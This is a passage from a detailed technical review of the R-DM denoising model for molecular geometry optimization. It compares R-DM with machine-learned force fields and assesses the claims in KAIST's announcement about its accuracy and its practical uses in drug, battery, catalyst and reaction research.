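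In a comparison of DFT energies for 100 relaxed structures, most of the MLFF's structures had lower energies than the reference structures. So did most of those from GFN2-xTB, by a smaller margin. The reference structures are minima of DFTB3, but the MLFF was trained on forces from a more accurate DFT method, so it moved the atoms to that method's minima, which counted as an error by RMSD. The researchers themselves say that the RMSD comparison therefore favours MoreRed, while the energy comparison favours the MLFF.

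They also relaxed the reference structures further with the MLFF and retrained MoreRed on the results. The new MoreRed reached energies comparable to the MLFF's, and its RMSD ratios rose. So a denoising model can find low-energy structures if it trains on them, but here it needed the MLFF to make its training data, which cancelled the saving.

The Gaussian noise test also gave MoreRed an advantage, because it had trained on this kind of noise, while the MLFF had trained only on distortions along natural vibrations. R-DM is similarly weak on collapsed structures, which its training data didn't cover.

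Training took 1.45 days for MoreRed and more than seven for the MLFF on the same type of graphics processor. A single step on one structure took about the same time with both, 0.03 seconds for MoreRed and 0.02 for the MLFF. MoreRed could process 128 structures together, at 0.0004 seconds each, but the researchers ran the MLFF on one structure at a time, so these times don't show how fast an MLFF can be.

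R-DM and MoreRed have nearly the same median energy error on QM7-X, so R-DM would probably show a similar pattern there. But Woo and colleagues' energy error would be a poor test of this, because an MLFF would score worse for finding structures more stable than the reference. QM9 is better suited, provided that the MLFF was trained on data from the same DFT method as the references.

### Models in between

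Some models use the machinery of an MLFF without any quantum-chemical forces. Cheng (2024), in *Response Matching for Generating Materials and Molecules*, moves the atoms of a stable structure at random, by up to 1.6 Å for small molecules, and pretends that a spring pulls each atom back:

F̃ᵢ = −k · Δrᵢ,

where Δrᵢ is the displacement of atom i and k is a chosen constant. An extra repulsive force keeps atoms from coming too close. Cheng then trains an ordinary MLFF on these invented forces. To generate a molecule, a program places atoms at random and an optimizer follows the forces until they are negligible, as in a normal relaxation. The model for small molecules had only 16,490 parameters and trained in about a day on a laptop.

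Because the network is an MLFF, it also outputs an energy, although it wasn't trained on real energies. Across 7,211 molecules, this pseudo-energy had a correlation of 0.98 with the true atomization energy. Most of the correlation comes from size, since a molecule with more atoms has more of both. But Cheng also found a significant correlation per atom among molecules with the same composition, which size can't explain. The comparison was between different molecules, so it doesn't show that the pseudo-energy can rank conformers of one molecule.

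Hessmann and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MoreRed, took a similar route in May 2026. Their model learns the pseudo-energy

E = ‖X − X₀‖²,

where X₀ is the stable structure and X the distorted one. The resulting force is −2(X − X₀), so a longer force means more noise, and the network needs no separate input for the noise level. R-DM avoids that input too. The two models differ mainly in geometry, since this pseudo-energy uses ordinary distance. Hessmann and colleagues can also start from pure noise, and they describe R-DM as an optimizer for structures near equilibrium. They tested their model on generating valid molecules and did not compare its accuracy with R-DM's.

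Neither method requires ordinary distance, so one could train an MLFF on R-DM's geodesic bowl instead. This would combine the new metric with a proper stopping rule.

### Where MLFFs stand in 2026

The MLFF in MoreRed's experiment was trained on one dataset of very small molecules. Later models are trained on far more data. In 2025 Meta and several universities and laboratories released Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25). According to The Decoder's *Meta introduces OMol25 and UMA, new open AI tools for molecular research*, it contains over 100 million DFT calculations, which took more than 6 billion hours of computing. It covers small organic molecules, fragments of proteins and DNA, metal complexes and electrolytes, in systems of up to 350 atoms (Semafor's *Meta releases new data set, AI model*). Published results for R-DM cover only molecules with at most nine atoms besides hydrogen, and only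 seven elements across its three datasets.

DFT calculations for R-DM's 100,000 QM9 molecules would take about 130,000 processor-core hours at the rate Woo and colleagues measured. Comparing this figure with OMol25's overstates R-DM's advantage, because OMol25's molecules are larger and much more varied.

These are some of the main models:

- **UMA**, Meta's universal model, trained on about 500 million structures. The small version has 150 million parameters, of which it uses about 6 million at a time. The medium one has 1.4 billion.
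- **eSEN** and **MACE-OMol25**, two other networks trained on OMol25.
- **AIMNet2**, which calculates the long-range attraction and repulsion between charges explicitly.
- **MACE-OFF**, a model for organic molecules.
- **AceFF-2**, a model for drug-like molecules from January 2026.

*MLIPAudit* (2025), a set of benchmarks for MLFFs, shows what such models do well. Scores run up to 1:

| Test | Cases | UMA, small | MACE-OFF |
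|---|---|---|---|
| Reference structures stay stable | 220 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Flat rings stay flat | 6 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Energy of twisting about a bond | 500 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Energies of conformers | 3 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Energies of tautomers | 1,391 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Reactions | 11,961 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Tautomers are forms of a compound that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits. Both models predict structures much better than relative energies, so a model that can rank conformers in principle may not rank them well, though three test cases are very few. The high scores for flat rings are relevant to R-DM because its metric is barely sensitive to small out-of-plane movements.

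MLFFs also fail on some molecules. *AceFF* (2026) reports relaxing 2,859 drug-like molecules, starting from the shapes they have when bound to proteins. AceFF-2 broke two of them apart (0.07%) and AIMNet2 broke eight (0.3%). A version of AceFF-2 trained on OMol25 broke seven apart, and removing its explicit term for the forces between charges fixed all seven. Woo and colleagues haven't published how often R-DM's structures diverge, so its failure rate can't be compared with these.

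Poor starting structures also remain a problem for MLFFs. *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Force Fields for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026) relaxed trial crystal structures with an MLFF, both directly and after a first relaxation with a classical force field. For most crystals, both routes led to the same energy. But for UMA, despite its wide range of training data, the two energies differed by up to about 38 kcal/mol in one direction and 42 in the other. The study concludes that MACE-OFF is more reliable for this purpose because its energy surface is smoother, although UMA had agreed well with reference energies near equilibrium.

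Errors in an MLFF's structures come almost entirely from its energy surface, because the optimizer contributes very little. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) tested two relaxation algorithms designed by language models. When a new algorithm and Sella, an established one, both converged, their final structures differed by a median of 0.0005 Å on the main test set, excluding hydrogen atoms.

### The test that is missing

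Woo and colleagues' result tables don't include any machine-learned force fields, and later work hasn't made the comparison either. Hessmann and colleagues discuss R-DM but don't run it, and the studies of UMA and competing models leave it out.

*A Cross-Domain Graph Learning Protocol for Single-Step Molecular Geometry Refinement* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. It introduces GeoOpt-Net, which corrects an MMFF structure in a single pass, and tests it on 1,000 drug-like molecules against UMA, GFN2-xTB and others. In the three printed examples, UMA's structures are 0.57 to 1.08 Å from the DFT reference, with energy errors of 0.6 to 4.1 kcal/mol. Errors this large probably mean that UMA's structure was a different conformer, although Liu and colleagues attribute them to local inaccuracies in the geometry. The plain RDKit structures in the same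 examples are also about 1 Å off, even though the DFT optimizations are supposed to have started from structures of that kind. If so, the test is a poor measure of how accurately UMA places atoms within a basin.

A fair test would start R-DM and the machine-learned force field from the same structures and check that each run ends in the same basin as a DFT optimization from that structure. Both models would also have to be trained on data from the same level of theory, which would probably mean retraining one of them.

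*Augmenting Molecular Graphs with Geometries via Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) uses suitable measures, including the share of structures whose DFT energy is within 1 kcal/mol of the DFT-relaxed structure, the share of runs that diverge, and the share of runs whose largest remaining force is below 0.05 electronvolts per ångström. The first would replace R-DM's mean and median with the number a user most wants, and the second would count the failures now missing from R-DM's tables.

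### Was it the first to judge stability?

Woo Youn Kim said that the AI judged molecular stability on its own, but judging stability means determining which of two structures has the lower energy, and R-DM can't do that. Researchers have built MLFFs to do it from the start, and Woo and colleagues' own reference list includes a neural-network energy surface from 2007. If the claim means judging stability without training on energies, it fits Cheng's model better, since that model came out in October 2024 and its pseudo-energy follows the real energy across thousands of molecules.

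Earlier denoising models on curved spaces, such as torsional diffusion, changed only selected coordinates, as Woo and colleagues point out. R-DM seems to be the first denoising model that moves every atom and also draws its noise and measures its errors with a metric designed to follow energy. That supports calling the method new, which is a much narrower claim than calling R-DM the first AI to understand the principles of chemistry.

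### Is its accuracy the world's highest?

ET-Flow already had better recall than R-DM for conformers, and MoreRed had matched R-DM's median energy error for relaxation. Because the comparison included no MLFF, nobody could know in February 2026 whether R-DM was the most accurate AI method for structure optimization. GeoOpt-Net also appeared in January 2026. Liu and colleagues report RMSDs below 0.001 Å for most of their drug-like molecules, against R-DM's median of 0.031 Å on QM9. That is nearly as close as two optimizers come to each other on the same energy surface, which is surprising for a single pass on molecules larger than those in training, so a test on QM9 would be useful.

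By October, *Transformer-inspired architectures make machine-learned electron densities accurate and transferable* (Woo, 2026) provided a more direct comparison. Its author, Jeheon Woo, is apparently the same researcher who shared first authorship of the R-DM paper. Its networks predict a molecule's electron density, so a DFT program needs only one pass, instead of repeated SCF cycles, to get the energy and forces.

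Woo optimized 200 QM9 test molecules. As in R-DM's main test, the starting structures came from relaxing the reference structures with MMFF94. Every run converged, in about 16 steps. The final structures were a median of 0.002 to 0.005 Å from the ones that full DFT reached from the same starting structures, and at least 97% were within 0.1 Å. R-DM's median is 6 to 15 times as large.

Woo's test used a different functional, PBE, and compared each result with a DFT run from the same starting structure, which removes most cases where the reference lies in another basin. But those cases have little effect on R-DM's median, so they can't explain a gap of this size. The bigger difference is in computing. Woo's method still performs a quantum-chemical step in every round, while R-DM needs only a small neural network and a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

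In a narrow sense, R-DM did have the best result in February 2026. Among the denoising models that Woo and colleagues tested for structure optimization, it had the lowest median RMSD on both QM9 and QM7-X. On QM9, the only other denoising model they tested was their own baseline, and on QM7-X, R-DM's median RMSD was only 0.004 Å lower than MoreRed's.

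## Which practical uses has the model been shown to support?

Woo and colleagues have directly tested one practical use of R-DM, giving DFT a better starting structure for small organic molecules. R-DM roughly halved the time DFT spent on SCF cycles. Most of the uses in KAIST's announcement involve larger molecules, other elements, crystals or reactions, and nobody appears to have published R-DM results for any of these.

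### A better start for DFT

The evidence comes from DFT optimizations of QM9 molecules, which Woo and colleagues ran from both the MMFF and the R-DM structures. The table covers the 964 molecules for which both starting structures led to the same final structure. A force call is one round of the optimization loop.

| | From MMFF | From R-DM |
|---|---|---|
| Force calls, mean | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Force calls, median | 8 | 3 |
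| SCF cycles, mean | 95.4 | 45.6 |
| SCF time, mean | 1,200 s | 573 s |
| SCF time, median | 1,110 s | 473 s |

Each calculation used four processor cores, but Woo and colleagues don't specify whether the times are elapsed times or processor times added up over the four cores. If they are elapsed times, screening 10,000 such molecules one after another would take 139 days from MMFF structures and 66 days from R-DM's, a saving of 73 days, or about 7,000 core-hours. If they are added-up processor times, the saving is about 1,700 core-hours.

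R-DM's own running time hardly matters here. On 16 processor threads, it takes 0.55 seconds per molecule with 128 steps and 0.07 seconds with 16 steps, so 10,000 molecules would take about an hour and a half or 12 minutes, respectively.

The whole DFT job probably speeds up by less than half, though. Woo and colleagues calculated the curvature of the energy surface at each starting structure. That calculation takes a good deal of time, about the same from either start, and presumably isn't included in the SCF time. They also kept the settings of the original QM9 calculations, which limit the optimizer's first step to a sixth of the program's default. This limit slows runs that start further from the minimum, so it may exaggerate R-DM's advantage.

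It may seem odd that a 24-fold drop in the median energy error only halves the work. Near a minimum, an optimizer typically cuts the remaining energy error by some factor c in each round, so the number of rounds is roughly

n ≈ ln(E_start / E_end) / ln c.

If each round divides the error by a constant factor c, dividing the starting error by 24 removes a fixed number of rounds. The median fell by five rounds, which corresponds to c ≈ 1.9. Even a perfect starting structure would need one force call to confirm that the forces are small enough.

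### Other ways to save the same time

An ordinary diffusion model had already reduced the number of DFT steps by a similar amount. In *Investigating the behavior of diffusion models for accelerating electronic structure calculations*, Rothchild, Rosen and colleagues (2024) took a model that generates molecules from pure noise and ran only its last 20 or 50 steps, starting from MMFF structures of QM9 molecules. With 50 diffusion steps, the median number of DFT steps fell by 57%. For R-DM, the median fell by 63%, but the two tests used different optimizers and stopping rules, so the difference means little. Rothchild and colleagues also built their starting structures from the list of atoms and bonds, as a chemist with a new molecule would, whereas R-DM's came from relaxed DFT structures.

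E-DM used ordinary Cartesian noise. Woo and colleagues didn't run the DFT follow-up from its structures, so it is unclear how much of R-DM's saving comes from the Riemannian metric.

MMFF structures are also a weak baseline. Many chemists first relax a structure with a semi-empirical method such as GFN2-xTB, which is usually more accurate than a force field. *Improved Configurational Sampling Protocol for Large Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* tested such a step on clusters of ten sulphuric acid and ten dimethylamine molecules. Relaxing the force-field structures with GFN1-xTB took a few minutes and cut the total DFT time, normally 10 to 25 hours, by 30 to 50%. These loosely bound clusters are very different from QM9 molecules, but the result suggests that R-DM would save less time over a semi-empirical start than over MMFF.

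R-DM also isn't clearly faster than the semi-empirical methods. In *Ultrafast Computational Screening of Molecules with Inverted Singlet–Triplet Energy Gaps*, fully relaxing a flat, nitrogen-containing ring molecule took an average of 0.23 seconds with GFN2-xTB, 0.57 seconds with a machine-learned force field, and 0.01 seconds with MMFF. The hardware and molecules differ from those in R-DM's test, but the times are of the same order as R-DM's. The study also found that some screens can skip DFT structures, since its predictions of an electronic property were about as good with GFN2-xTB structures. MMFF structures weren't accurate enough. R-DM might also provide structures for such screens, but it would have to outperform GFN2-xTB, which already works for them.

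For machine-learned force fields, the closest evidence comes from transition states. *moTSart* started DFT searches from 150 rough guesses for one class of organic reactions. The mean number of DFT cycles was 19.2 without refinement, 14.9 after refinement with an eSEN force field and 11.5 after refinement with a dedicated model trained on only 544 reactions. Like R-DM on QM9, the dedicated model had the advantage of being trained on structures at the same level of theory as the final DFT search, whereas the force field was trained at a different level.

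Liu and colleagues found something similar for stable structures. A third of GeoOpt-Net's structures met all of DFT's default convergence criteria before any optimization, while none from GFN2-xTB or UMA did. Unlike their RMSD comparison, this count doesn't depend on which conformer is used as the reference, and it would be a useful test for R-DM too.

A chemist can also improve the optimizer instead of the starting structure. On one set of molecules, the better of the two algorithms in *Optimizing the Optimizer* needed only 40% of the usual DFT force calls. Combining the two approaches probably wouldn't multiply the savings, because a good starting structure leaves fewer rounds for a better optimizer to remove.

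### Drug development

R-DM's published tests cover isolated molecules with up to nine atoms other than hydrogen. Aspirin, a small drug, has 13. The tested molecules are made of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, sulphur and chlorine. Many drugs contain no other elements, so the main gaps in testing are size and flexibility.

Rothchild and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion model on drug-like molecules, most with 22 to 29 heavy atoms. Its structures were on average 8.3 kcal/mol higher in energy than the relaxed ones, compared with 14.3 for MMFF, but the median number of relaxation steps fell by only 7%. This test used GFN2-xTB instead of DFT, and the model was still improving slowly after about 700 hours of additional training on eight GPUs. R-DM might do better because it doesn't also have to learn to invent molecules, but a 57% saving on QM9 doesn't guarantee a large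 saving on drug-like molecules.

A drug works in water and usually binds to a protein. Both can favour a shape that isn't the most stable one for the isolated molecule, and may not even be a minimum for it. In a vacuum, a charged group that extends toward the protein may instead fold back onto the rest of the molecule. Woo and colleagues trained R-DM only on isolated molecules, so it would correct the drug's shape as if the water and protein weren't there. To account for them, R-DM would need training structures that contain water or parts of a protein.

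R-DM could still help with an early step in which chemists calculate the properties of many candidate molecules, each in isolation, but it would first need testing on molecules of realistic size.

### Is the method limited by size?

Woo and colleagues reply that their approach "is not inherently restricted by molecular size" and that the computing time for quantum chemistry kept their tests small. The mathematics mostly supports the first claim.

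The metric uses every pair of atoms, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of atoms. An average QM9 molecule has 18 atoms, which make 153 pairs. A typical drug-like molecule with 44 atoms has 946 pairs, and a system of 1,000 atoms has about 500,000.

The work of computing geodesics grows faster with the number of atoms, N. At each point along a geodesic, the program needs the pseudoinverse of the matrix J, which has one row per pair of atoms and three columns per atom. A standard calculation takes a number of operations proportional to the number of rows times the square of the number of columns, so it grows as N⁴, or about 36-fold from 18 to 44 atoms. Most of this work is done during training.

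Even if R-DM's whole running time grew by a factor of 36, a correction would take about 20 seconds. The running time of standard DFT grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of atoms, so the average optimization starting from an MMFF structure would go from 20 minutes to nearly five hours, and R-DM's time would still be negligible by comparison. For 1,000 atoms, R-DM's N⁴ growth would be prohibitive, but a program could leave out distant pairs of atoms, whose q-coordinates barely change, so that the number of pairs grew only in proportion to N.

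Accuracy is the harder problem for large molecules. Turning part of a molecule by 10° moves an atom 3 Å from the axis by about 0.5 Å, but an atom 10 Å away by about 1.7 Å. A twist error that barely changes the energy of a small molecule can therefore push two distant groups of a large one into each other. Large molecules also have more energy basins, so a starting structure from MMFF is more likely to be in the wrong one. If the error per heavy atom stayed the same as on QM9, the mean energy error for a molecule with 25 heavy atoms would be about 2.2 kcal/mol.

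The computing time for DFT only partly justifies not testing this. Calculating RMSDs would require no new DFT calculations, because reference structures already exist in QM40, a public collection of 160,000 larger, drug-like molecules optimized with the same functional and basis set as QM9. Liu and colleagues trained GeoOpt-Net partly on this collection. Calculating energy errors would require one DFT energy per corrected structure. By the same N³ scaling, that takes about half an hour for a molecule with 44 atoms, so a test on 100 molecules would take a little over two days on four cores.

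### Batteries and catalysts

Some battery molecules are within R-DM's range. Ethylene carbonate, a common solvent in lithium-ion batteries, has only six heavy atoms, all carbon or oxygen. But the electrolyte also contains a lithium salt, often one with phosphorus, and R-DM has not been trained on lithium or phosphorus. The arrangement of solvent molecules around a lithium ion matters as much as their shapes.

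Electrodes are usually crystals, in which a small unit of atoms repeats in every direction. To relax a crystal, a model often has to change the size and shape of this unit as well as the atomic positions, which adds six variables (three lengths and three angles) that R-DM lacks. *Equivariant Atomic and Lattice Modeling Using Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes E³Relax, a model built to adjust both the unit and the atomic positions. For layered crystals and for molybdenum disulphide with defects, starting DFT from E³Relax's output substantially reduced the number of steps remaining. One-off correction can therefore work for solids, though this evidence comes from a different model than R-DM.

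Catalysts pose further problems because many are metal surfaces or complexes, and the molecules on them have partly formed or broken bonds. R-DM's metric weights distances by covalent radius and a curve designed for ordinary bonds, and nobody has checked how well the metric tracks the energy of a molecule on a metal surface.

A working version of R-DM would be far more valuable for catalyst surfaces than for small molecules. Each of the 1.3 million relaxations in OC20, a dataset of molecules on catalyst surfaces, had a limit of 1,728 core-hours, according to Rothchild and colleagues. An average QM9 molecule in R-DM's test took at most about 1.3 core-hours of SCF time. But R-DM would first need to train on many relaxed surfaces.

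### Chemical accidents

Predicting how quickly spilled chemicals react requires the height of the energy barrier, and therefore the transition state. *GoFlow* notes that transition states last only femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so researchers have long had to find them by calculation. R-DM moves structures to energy minima, and Woo and colleagues tested it only on stable structures. They suggest that the same principle could extend to other kinds of simulation, but the published model can at most supply the structures of a reaction's reactants and products.

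KAIST's claim about reaction paths fits TSDiff, the group's earlier model for transition states, much better than it fits R-DM. Kim and colleagues tested TSDiff on 1,197 gas-phase organic reactions. They generated eight structures for each reaction and used DFT to search for a transition state near each structure. The search found one in 97% of cases.

They then took one transition state per reaction and followed the path of steepest descent down both sides. In 83.4% of the reactions, the path led to the right starting molecules and products. The figure rises to 90.6% if we exclude 95 reactions whose reference transition states failed the same check. That may be slightly too high, since a reaction could still have a direct path even if its reference transition state failed. TSDiff also found 513 paths with lower barriers than those in the reference data.

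TSDiff takes 5,000 steps and a few seconds per reaction, but the DFT calculations that follow take far longer. Its training reactions contain only hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, while many hazardous chemicals contain chlorine, sulphur or phosphorus. An accident can also involve many reactions at once, in air, in water or on hot surfaces. Other researchers have since used TSDiff as a baseline, including in *Flow matching for reaction pathway generation*, where the reactions have at most seven heavy atoms.

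The R-DM paper itself contains no test on a reaction, although the accident-prevention programme supported all four of its authors.

### Code and adoption

Woo and colleagues have published R-DM's code on GitHub under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it, including commercially. They also archived version 0.0.2 on Zenodo, a public repository for research data and software, under the model's old name, R-DSM.

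For structures from another functional or basis set, a user would have to retrain the model on minima from that method or accept a few more rounds of DFT to reach that method's minimum. The same applies to molecules that contain bromine, phosphorus or a metal.

No other group appears to have published results in 2026 using the code. In April, Lab Online's *This AI model judges molecular stability on its own, researchers say* (2026) repeated KAIST's list of uses and the description of R-DM as an "AI simulator" for research and development, but gave no example of anyone using it.
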